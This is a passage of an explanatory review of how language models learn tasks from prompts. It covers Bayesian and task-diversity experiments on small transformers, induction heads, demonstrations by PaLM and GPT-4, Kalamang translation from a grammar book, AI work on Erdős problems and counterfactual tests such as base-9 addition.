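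$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\; p(t \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(t \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \pi(t) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n, y_n \mid t)$$

where $\pi(t)$ is the share of task $t$ in pretraining. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give a neat example. Suppose the prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, and then asks about the USA. "Name the capital" and "name the largest city" fit both pairs equally well, so the answer depends on which task was commoner in pretraining. If the pairs are Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, the capital reading drops out and the answer should be New York.

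This account explains the random-label results fairly well. The example inputs are also evidence about the task, so a list of film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" suggests sentiment analysis even when the labels are random. If a task never occurred in pretraining, however, $\pi(t) = 0$, and under this account no number of examples can raise its probability above zero. The model can then only answer with some mixture of the tasks that did occur in pretraining.

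Testing that limit requires a complete list of the tasks in the training data. Nobody has such a list for web text, so researchers have used models trained without any text.

### Transformers that fit linear functions

Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each sequence consisted of inputs and outputs of one hidden linear function, and the network had to predict the next output. Its predictions were about as good as those of least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. A transformer can therefore carry out something like a fitting procedure while it processes a prompt. But every training sequence used a freshly drawn function, so training had covered the whole range of functions evenly. The test functions were new only as individual examples of a kind the network had practised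 extensively.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the number of different tasks a network was trained on. Each task was a list $w$ of eight numbers, and each example followed $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$, so $y$ was the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, plus random noise. They drew $M$ lists from a normal distribution before training, and every training sequence used one of them. They then tested the network on new lists. Because the setting was so simple, they could work out the best possible strategy for the training lists and for new lists, and check which one the network resembled.

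For the training tasks the best strategy is to average the $M$ known lists, giving each a weight according to how well it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $E_i$ is the total squared error of training task $i$ on the examples. This task averaging is Xie and colleagues' account with the numbers filled in. For tasks drawn from the full normal distribution the best strategy is ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

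$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ holds their outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. No training task appears in this formula.

A case with a single input shows how much the two can differ. Suppose training contains only two tasks, with slopes 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. The new task has slope 0.5. The prompt contains the examples (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), followed by the input $x = 4$, for which the correct output is 2.

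| Examples used | Slope, task averaging | Slope, ridge regression | Prediction at 4, task averaging | Prediction at 4, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.40 | 3.86 | 1.60 |
| (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 4.00 | 1.90 |

After one example, the squared errors of the two known slopes are 0.25 and 2.25, so their weights are $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ and $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.01$. The average is already close to 1, and the next example moves it closer. With more examples, task averaging puts more weight on a wrong slope because the true slope is not one of the two known slopes. If the true slope had been 1, task averaging would have been more accurate, with a final prediction of 4.00 against 3.81 for ridge regression.

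### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues' main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences, each with up to 16 examples. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like task averaging, and its predictions were excellent on those tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 it predicted new tasks as well as ridge regression.

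This result is odd because task averaging has the lowest possible training loss, however many tasks there are. Training pushes the network towards task averaging, and the network generalises only because it doesn't fully learn to do this. It had plenty of training data for each task, since even with 32,768 tasks it saw nearly 4,000 sequences of each.

The team then doubled and quadrupled the amount of training without adding tasks. The extra training moved the network away from ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. The paper's threshold is the point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks where the effect reverses. Below it, more training on the same tasks makes the network worse at new ones.

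Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network does better on new tasks by accident, because it cannot store thousands of lists exactly and blurs them together. They compared it with a blurred version of task averaging, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better. They also trained a smaller network for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When they raised the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, whereas the number of lists needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. So the network can't be relying on a close match among the tasks it has stored.

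Xie and colleagues' account works well below the threshold, but the strict limit fails above it. Part of the account still holds there, because ridge regression is also a form of Bayesian inference. Its prior covers every possible list instead of only the $M$ that occurred in training, so the network in effect behaves as if it had been trained on tasks outside those $M$.

### Induction heads

These experiments compare a network's predictions with formulas and leave open how the network arrives at them. One well-known proposal for the mechanism comes from Olsson and colleagues (2022), who studied parts of the transformer that they call induction heads. An attention head is a component that, while the network processes one token, fetches information from earlier tokens. An induction head uses this to continue a pattern by copying. Take the meaningless sequence "zek mib tol zek", and suppose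 each word is one token:

1. In an early layer, a different head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "mib" now carries the information "comes after zek".
2. In a later layer, at the final "zek", the induction head searches the earlier positions for one that comes after "zek". It finds "mib".
3. The head copies "mib" towards the output, which raises the probability that "mib" comes next.

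This mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean or on whether the sequence ever occurred in training. A looser version that matches similar items as well as identical ones could handle the "foo" and "bar" prompts by finding earlier reviews that resemble the new one and copying their label. It would follow flipped labels for the same reason. Olsson and colleagues had direct causal evidence for the mechanism in small attention-only models. In larger models, their evidence was that induction heads form during training at about the same time as in-context learning improves, which suggests a link but doesn't prove it.

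Copying can't fully explain how models learn from examples in the prompt, because in the example above ridge regression predicts 1.90, a number that doesn't appear in the prompt. Other researchers have shown how a transformer's layers could carry out steps of gradient descent, the method used in training, on the examples in the prompt. Raventós and colleagues point out that further experiments are needed to show that trained networks actually do this.

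### Tasks outside the training range

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Tasks from a region excluded from training are harder, and results on them are mixed.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, represented each task as a list of ten numbers scaled to length one, which gives a direction, or a point on a sphere. They chose one direction as the pole and trained each network only on tasks within a certain angle of it, from 15° to 180°, the whole sphere. Networks trained on angles below about 120° did well inside the training region and badly far outside it. Those trained on wider angles did equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. Bayesian inference over the training region could not do this, since at best it would choose the nearest direction inside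 the region. When the examples were noisy, the change came at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a region extending 120° from the pole covers about 94% of directions, because most directions are close to perpendicular to the pole. The networks therefore had to be trained on tasks from nearly the whole sphere before they could handle the rest. However, the hardest test tasks were 55° away from any training task, and the critical angle was about the same in three dimensions, where the region covers only 75% of directions. Both facts suggest that the networks had learned a general method rather than filled in a small gap.

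Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, along with the angle. With too few tasks, the networks fitted only those tasks, however wide the region they came from. With many tasks from a narrow region, they could do new tasks inside that region. They could do new tasks anywhere only when trained on many tasks from a wide region.

Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained transformers on mixtures of several families of functions, and the transformers could work out which family a prompt came from. But according to Goddard and colleagues' summary of the work, the transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and outputs was of a kind absent from training, even after diverse pretraining.

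Hill and colleagues (2025) found that networks failed to generalise even among linear functions when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. The geometry may explain why. If there are ten inputs and the training tasks use only the first five, training gives the network no reason to take the other five into account, so it will fail on a task that depends on them. By contrast, Goddard and colleagues' wide regions contain tasks that use every input.

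These results are compatible. All of Goddard and colleagues' test tasks in the ten-dimensional experiment were linear functions of inputs that had been relevant in training, so learning to fit linear functions was enough to solve them. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested networks on a different kind of function. The networks could generalise to new functions from a family they had been trained on, but there is little sign that they could fit functions from a family absent from training.

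### Generalisation as unfinished memorisation

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, used kernel regression, a simpler and older method, to study why a network would stop short of task averaging when training pushes it in that direction. A kernel machine answers a new prompt by comparing it with every training prompt, using a fixed measure of similarity, and combining their answers accordingly. It can't build internal components such as induction heads. Yet on Raventós and colleagues' problem it too learned to do new tasks, and then lost the ability. As the amount of training data grew, its predictions first followed the average training task, then something close to ridge regression. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, the predictions end at task averaging, and a related type of simple network, which could train on more data, did move back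 towards it.

Their explanation is that simple learners pick up simple terms first. The task-averaging formula can be written as a sum of products of the numbers in the prompt, beginning with short products and going on to longer and longer ones. If the training tasks average out to zero, the important early part is

$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{d}{L + d + 1} \sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i \,(x_i^\top x_{\text{new}})$$

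for $L$ examples with $d$ inputs each, scaled to an average squared length of one. Each example contributes its output, multiplied by how closely its input points in the same direction as the new input. No training task appears in the expression, so it works for new tasks as well. On average it recovers a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the true $w$, which is 96% for 96 examples with three inputs. What distinguishes one training task from another comes in only with the longer products, which the machine learns later. On this view a model that generalises is one that has not finished memorising.

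On this account, task diversity means how closely the collection of training tasks matches a normal distribution, because the longer products depend on that match. The number of tasks matters only because a large random sample matches more closely than a small one. Turnbull and Simon tested the idea by choosing four tasks by hand, with three inputs, so that the tasks averaged to zero and spread equally in all directions. A simple network without learned features generalised almost perfectly from those four, and had not begun to memorise them after a billion training samples.

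They also trained transformers on 256 tasks. With an ordinary random set of tasks, the transformers came close to ridge regression and then drifted away from it. When they adjusted the set so that its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, matched that of a normal distribution, the transformers stayed close to ridge regression throughout training.

Raventós and colleagues see the threshold as a change in what the network learns, whereas in Turnbull and Simon's theory every such learner eventually memorises, given unlimited data. The two agree on what happens below the threshold, where Raventós and colleagues also saw networks approach ridge regression and then move away from it. Above the threshold, their small networks had not moved away after two million training steps, but might do so much later or never. Turnbull and Simon's transformers don't settle the matter, because 256 tasks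 is far below the threshold. Their theory covers only linear tasks with normally distributed inputs.

### Misleading instructions and composed tasks

Tong and colleagues kept the Bayesian account and asked what examples can do when pretraining never paired the instruction with the intended task. In their example, a user of Indian English asks a model to "revert", meaning "reply", but in the model's coding data the word mostly means "undo".

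Suppose the misleading word favours "undo" by 1,000 to 1, and each solved example favours "reply" by 3 to 1. Six examples give 729 to 1, which isn't enough, but seven give 2,187 to 1, which makes "reply" more likely. The word counts only once while the evidence from the examples multiplies, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This holds even if the user repeats the same word in every example. But if each example contains a new misleading word that favours the wrong task by 4 to 1, no number of examples is enough.

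The theorem depends on a generous assumption. Strictly, an instruction that never occurred with a task has probability zero under that task, which would rule the task out permanently. Tong and colleagues assume that the model treats the unfamiliar instruction as a finite distance from a familiar one, which makes the penalty finite. This is plausible for neural networks, but the generalisation comes from this assumption, which the theory does not derive.

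Their experiment tested Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, on a sum of two three-digit numbers. In one version, all the examples had a multiplication sign but gave the sum as the answer. The probability of the correct digits was unstable at first and settled as the number of examples grew towards 50. When the sign varied between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probability stayed unstable. This fits the theory, but the experiment used only one question, and nobody knows whether the model's training data included sums with the wrong sign. A separate test supports the point about evidence. With eight examples that paired countries with their distinctive national sports, the same model got 60.2% of new countries right, compared with 20.2% when the pairs fitted several rules.

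In this theory, examples alone can't select a whole task that is missing from pretraining. The model may still be able to do the task as a chain of familiar steps, each with its own prompt, but the errors of the steps add up. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to add six-digit numbers, and then gave it seven-digit sums with a plan. One plan split the sum into operations that the model had practised, and its steps were comparatively stable. Another plan required further seven-digit additions, and the model did worse with it than with no plan. The first plan recombined operations the model already knew, but the researchers supplied it, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find such a plan itself.

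### From linear functions to language

The experiments on small models show that a network trained only to predict the next item, on a finite set of tasks, can learn a procedure that works on tasks outside that set. A language model trained on prediction is therefore not necessarily recalling a task from its training.

The numbers do not carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure its diversity, so no one can say whether a language model is above or below a threshold like theirs. It is also unclear whether late memorisation is a danger for large models. The small networks saw each task thousands of times, and while some tasks in web text are at least that common, others may occur only once or twice.

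The advice to add tasks rather than more data on the same tasks has better support. In the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, performance on held-out tasks kept rising with the number of fine-tuning tasks, but using more than 64 examples per task did not improve it. Although these experiments involved fine-tuning rather than pretraining, the pattern is what one would expect from Raventós and colleagues' results.

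Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested real language models with some of the control of the small experiments. They created six artificial languages from two sets of grammar rules and three alphabets, and gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 sample strings. They counted a model as having learned a language if it gave correct strings a higher probability than slightly faulty ones. The models generalised only to languages close to the one in the samples, whether they saw the strings in the prompt or were fine-tuned on them. This result is closer to Yadlowsky and colleagues' than to Goddard and colleagues'.

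Performance from the prompt also varied greatly between models and depended on which tokens made up the alphabet, whereas a general procedure for learning a grammar would give the same result with any symbols. A language model's tokens have associations from pretraining, unlike the inputs to a network that has only processed random numbers. Those associations help when they agree with the task in the prompt and interfere when they don't, as they did when Flan-PaLM had to use "positive" to mean "negative".

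## Observations of released models doing unexpected tasks

The demonstrations that shaped opinion in 2022 and 2023 were far less controlled than these experiments. Researchers with early access to a large model thought of an odd request, tried it and published the answer.

### PaLM's explanations of jokes

Google engineers Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that PaLM could explain "novel jokes not found on the web". The prompt contained two jokes with explanations, then a new joke to explain. In their example, Google hires an eloquent whale for the team behind its TPU chips, and the whale shows them how to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that a pod can be a group of whales or a group of TPUs. Vice's *Google is teaching AI to explain your jokes to you* includes an odder joke, which asks for the difference between a zebra and an umbrella and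 then describes each. PaLM called it an anti-joke, because the answer is obvious when the listener expects a funny one.

To rule out copying, the PaLM team wrote all the test jokes themselves. They admitted, in a passage quoted by The Next Web (2022), that their jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations. The jokes were therefore new examples of familiar types. The whale joke is good evidence against copying, since few people outside Google had reason to joke about TPU pods.

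Narang and Chowdhery's announcement doesn't give a failure rate for the jokes or compare PaLM's explanations with an earlier model's. In another joke, someone who should be writing a paper plays with a language model for "10 minutes" and finds that hours have passed. PaLM wrote that it was about how time flies when you're having fun. GPT-3, given the same joke, wrote that the speaker got distracted and lost track of time. This explanation is about as good as PaLM's, so PaLM's ability was not obviously new, at least on that joke.

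### GPT-4 before its release

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 and published their results in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They claimed that it could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in fields from mathematics to law (quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here*, 2023). OpenAI promoted GPT-4 partly with exam scores, but Bubeck and colleagues made up their own tasks instead of relying on existing tests, because they had no access to the full training data and assumed that GPT-4 might have seen every published benchmark.

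One task given to GPT-4 was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. The task was novel because the set of objects was so odd. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* reports that GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top of them. The bottle went on the laptop, and the nail stood on the bottle cap with its point up. This order is sensible because it spreads the weight over all nine eggs. ChatGPT, the earlier model in the comparison, suggested balancing the eggs on the upright nail and putting the laptop and the book on top of them. GPT-4 did make a mistake in its reasoning. It claimed that the nail's "sharp tip will prevent it from rolling", according to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, when the flat head at the bottom would do that.

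The best-known prompt was "Draw a unicorn in TikZ". TikZ is a language for describing drawings in code, as shapes at given coordinates. The version of GPT-4 the team tested could not process images, but it wrote code for a crude, recognisable unicorn. The team repeated the request over about a month while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved with later versions of GPT-4. To check for copying, the team altered the code, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. GPT-4 added a horn in the right place, which it could not have done from a memorised unicorn alone, because it had to work out from the coordinates which shape was the head.

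A third task was a modern version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. The team changed the setting because the original story appears in many texts. In the new version, Alice puts a file in one shared folder, and Bob moves it to another without telling her. The models were asked where Alice would look for it. GPT-4 and ChatGPT correctly named the first folder, while text-davinci-003, an older model from the GPT-3 family, named the folder Bob had moved the file to.

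### Why developers find abilities after release

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave two reasons why a company can build a model without knowing what it can do.

Developers can predict a model's loss fairly accurately from its size, data and training compute, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a sum. A model whose loss on those tokens falls from 3 to almost 0 has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00003, which is too little to notice in the training figures.

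The other reason is that these models accept any text as input, so a company can't list everything that people might type. An ability stays unknown until someone writes a prompt that calls for it, and far more people write prompts after release. Users discovered chain of thought in GPT-3 this way. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players discovered that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

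The AI Dungeon players drew out abilities that GPT-3 already had. An ability can surprise a model's developers even if the training text contained many examples of it, so surprise alone is not evidence that a task was unseen.

### What a single success proves

Critics could object that the researchers chose which examples to publish. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. Selection matters less if the claim is only that the model can do something and the answer is too complicated to get right by luck. The unicorn code is that complicated, since it has to place many shapes correctly, but a model could answer the folder question correctly half the time by picking one of the two folders at random.

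Even a correct answer that nobody could guess is weak evidence of reliability. If researchers fix a task in advance, try it once and succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the model's success rate is at least 5%. If they try twenty tasks and publish the best result, a model with a 5% success rate on each task will succeed at least once 64% of the time. When the number of attempts is unknown, one success shows only that the success rate is above zero.

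Outside experts also could not verify the claims because Microsoft's researchers had used an unreleased early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid harmful content, according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Outsiders could run the same prompts on the public version, but a failure there would not refute a claim about a stronger model. Success on a later model is weaker evidence each year, because the prompts and answers have been online since March 2023 and the model may have been trained on them.

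Outsiders also could not search GPT-4's training data. Its ability to restore the missing horn in a unicorn drawing is good evidence that it had not copied a whole drawing, but it may have trained on many similar ones. None of these successes shows how often the model succeeds, how far the task can change before it fails, or whether it recombined familiar pieces or followed a general procedure.

### Kalamang from one grammar book

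A stricter test needs fixed questions, a score and material that the model has not already learned. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) describes such a test using Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. A linguist had recently documented the language in a grammar of about 500 pages. The team put material from the grammar, a word list and sample translations into the prompt, and asked language models to translate new sentences.

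The chrF metric scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shares with a reference translation. By this metric, the best models scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take the whole grammar book in one prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content.

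*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Gemini had learned the rules from the grammar by separating the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations. It also criticised the earlier tests because each translation direction had only 50 short, easy sentences, and the human may have learned from the test while taking it. In Google's evaluation, the same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, had rated both the model's translations and their own.

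Aycock and colleagues combined the two test sets and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. Their measure was chrF++, which also takes account of word order, so the scores are not comparable with those above:

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
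| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few retrieved examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the book. On their own, they produced all of the improvement in translation into English and about 85% of it into Kalamang. The remaining gap of 3.6 points shrank to 0.7 when the team laid out the example sentences neatly with word-by-word glosses. Translation quality closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. This may be why the explanations helped at all, since they mention Kalamang words. For translation into Kalamang, a short prompt of sentences chosen to match the words in the sentence being translated worked better than the whole book.

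Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 translating into English.

The explanations might be more useful for a task about grammar, so the team asked Gemini to label the parts of Kalamang words, such as the ending "-at" that marks *sor*, "fish", as the object of a verb. Gemini labelled 45.4% correctly with the book's examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Adding a compact list of the language's grammatical features to the examples raised accuracy to 46.1%, but with only 97 test sentences that difference could easily be chance.

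Without any material, Gemini scored 11.0 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 42.5 into Nepali, so it was not recalling Kalamang from its training. It translated new sentences in a language it hardly knew, but translation was a very familiar task, and Gemini seems to have done it by finding and recombining examples. There is little sign that it applied the rules in the book.

### Unsolved mathematics problems

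A sceptic could still suspect that the training data included some Kalamang text. Training data cannot include a solution to an unsolved mathematics problem, provided that the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, a model that OpenAI's researchers had credited with solving such a problem had only found an existing solution in the literature.

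Real solutions to Erdős problems followed in January 2026, but as with the demonstrations of 2023, people announced successes and rarely mentioned failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reports that the success rate in one database of attempts was 1 to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, only a stored collection of mathematics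 papers dated up to 2022.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI, the research institute that ran the tests, then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, for five solved problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
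|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 are an example, because their 16 subsets give every total from 0 to 15 exactly once. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of $n$ numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had a largest number of about $0.22 \times 2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are such sets in which every number is at most $\varepsilon 2^n$.

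These runs give a failure rate, which the earlier demonstrations did not. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% overall, but its success rate varied by problem. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while 56 of the others remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts. In some of those attempts, it may have found the argument but failed to write the proof in Lean, which can be far harder. An earlier AI proof for another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary form and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

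Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released together that month. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so the figure is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 2.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after several independent programs had checked it and confirmed that it proves the right statement. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*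 (2026), steered the search, so the result does not test what a model can do alone. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet expert in those parts of the argument.

None of these solutions can be a copy of a known one, but they may still combine known methods. Alpöge's approach starts from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods, which everyone had missed, may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to judge how much of a proof is new. Models also practise proving theorems extensively in training, so an open problem is a new instance of a familiar task. Solving one is evidence of depth in that task, but gives little evidence about whether a model can do a kind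 of task that its training left out.

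## Tests that alter familiar tasks or invent new ones

Researchers can test whether a model is recalling a task or following a procedure by keeping the procedure and changing a condition that most text takes for granted. In 2023, Wu and colleagues did this with eleven tasks, pairing the usual form of each, such as addition in base 10, with a counterfactual variant, such as addition in base 9. They gave both forms to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM 2. For most tasks, they asked once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning.

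### Adding in base 9

The earlier sum, 48 + 76, follows the same steps in base 9 as in base 10, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 8 and 6 make fourteen, which is one ten and four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. Then 4, 7 and the carried 1 make twelve, which is one ten and two, so the answer is 124. In base 9, the columns still add up to fourteen and twelve, but fourteen is one nine and five, and twelve is one nine and three, so the answer is 135.

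Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 two-digit sums for each base. Outside base 10 they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the instruction would get none of them right. A model could also fail because it didn't understand the instruction, and to rule that out they added a comprehension check, a much easier question under the same changed rule. For arithmetic, the check asked which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 50 comes after 48. GPT-4's accuracies, in per cent, were these:

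| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, answer only | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Addition, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 usually identified correctly when to carry in base 9, but it got most of the sums wrong. The other three models did worse and got less than 10% right when reasoning step by step. They also failed many of the comprehension checks, so it is less clear why they got the sums wrong.

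### Python, chess and a card game

Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what short programs would print in an invented version of Python that numbers the first item of a list 1 instead of 0. Item 4 of the string "qrstu" is "u" in Python but "t" in the invented language. In chess, GPT-4 had to judge whether an opening of four moves was legal, first with the usual starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. The third task used the card game SET, in which each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number. Three cards form a set if, for each attribute, they are all the same or all different. The altered rule required exactly two of the three cards to share a number. Given two cards, GPT-4 had to find the third on the board.

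| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check, altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Python programs | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging chess openings | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

(GPT-4, step by step, in per cent.)

The study is best known for the large drops, but it also found that the models still scored above chance on most of the altered tasks. In SET, GPT-4 chose the right card 61% of the time, while guessing among the ten remaining cards would be right 10% of the time. The chess result is less convincing, because GPT-4 scored 53.6% on 400 openings, which could be luck when guessing gives 50%. But every opening was legal under exactly one of the two starting positions, so a perfect chess player who ignored the swap would have scored zero. GPT-4 was therefore taking some account of the swap, though not reliably. It did worse than chance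 on one task. When the researchers turned the compass directions on a map by 180 degrees, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 9% of rooms, while guessing would give about 17%.

The third finding is that models that did better on the usual form of a task mostly did better on the altered form, and problems harder in one form were harder in the other. As the sums grew from two digits to three and then four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 87.1% and then 83.4% in base 10, and from 38.6% to 32.2% and then 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two forms share some reasoning, and conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

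They also suggest that accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 because the model had memorised answers. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since there are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. GPT-4 more likely had a procedure for base 10 that it had been trained on much more.

The study also included a harder version of the unicorn test. GPT-4 wrote code to draw 100 everyday objects, upright and then flipped or rotated, without using any command that rotates a drawing. Human judges accepted 86% of the upright drawings but 47% to 52% of the turned ones. GPT-4 had been able to put a missing horn back on an upright unicorn, but its drawing of a turned one was hard to recognise.

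### Are the variants simply harder?

The altered tasks may be harder for anybody. Base-11 addition uses one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Another of the eleven tasks asks for a note of a melody in an unusual key, and a musician may first recall the note in the usual key and then have to transpose it. Wu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this difference in difficulty, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. They chose variants about as hard as the originals, and they argue that a model that has to go through the usual key already depends on it.

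Difficulty alone would not explain how GPT-4's scores varied across number bases and altered maps. Base 8 and base 9 should be about equally hard, but programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9 when it gave only the answer. It also did better in base 16, which programmers also use, than in base 11, although base 16 has five more digits to learn. On the map task, swapping north and south lowered its score from 98% to 71%, while swapping east and west lowered it to 23%. The researchers point out that the vertical axis points in opposite directions in different plotting software, so the north-south swap was probably more familiar.

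These drops can understate a model's ability. When the prompt contained 16 worked sums, GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and in base 8 it reached 99.9%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained in base 9. But the examples closed about four-fifths of the original gap without changing the model's parameters, so GPT-4 must have been capable of much better base-9 addition than its first score suggested.

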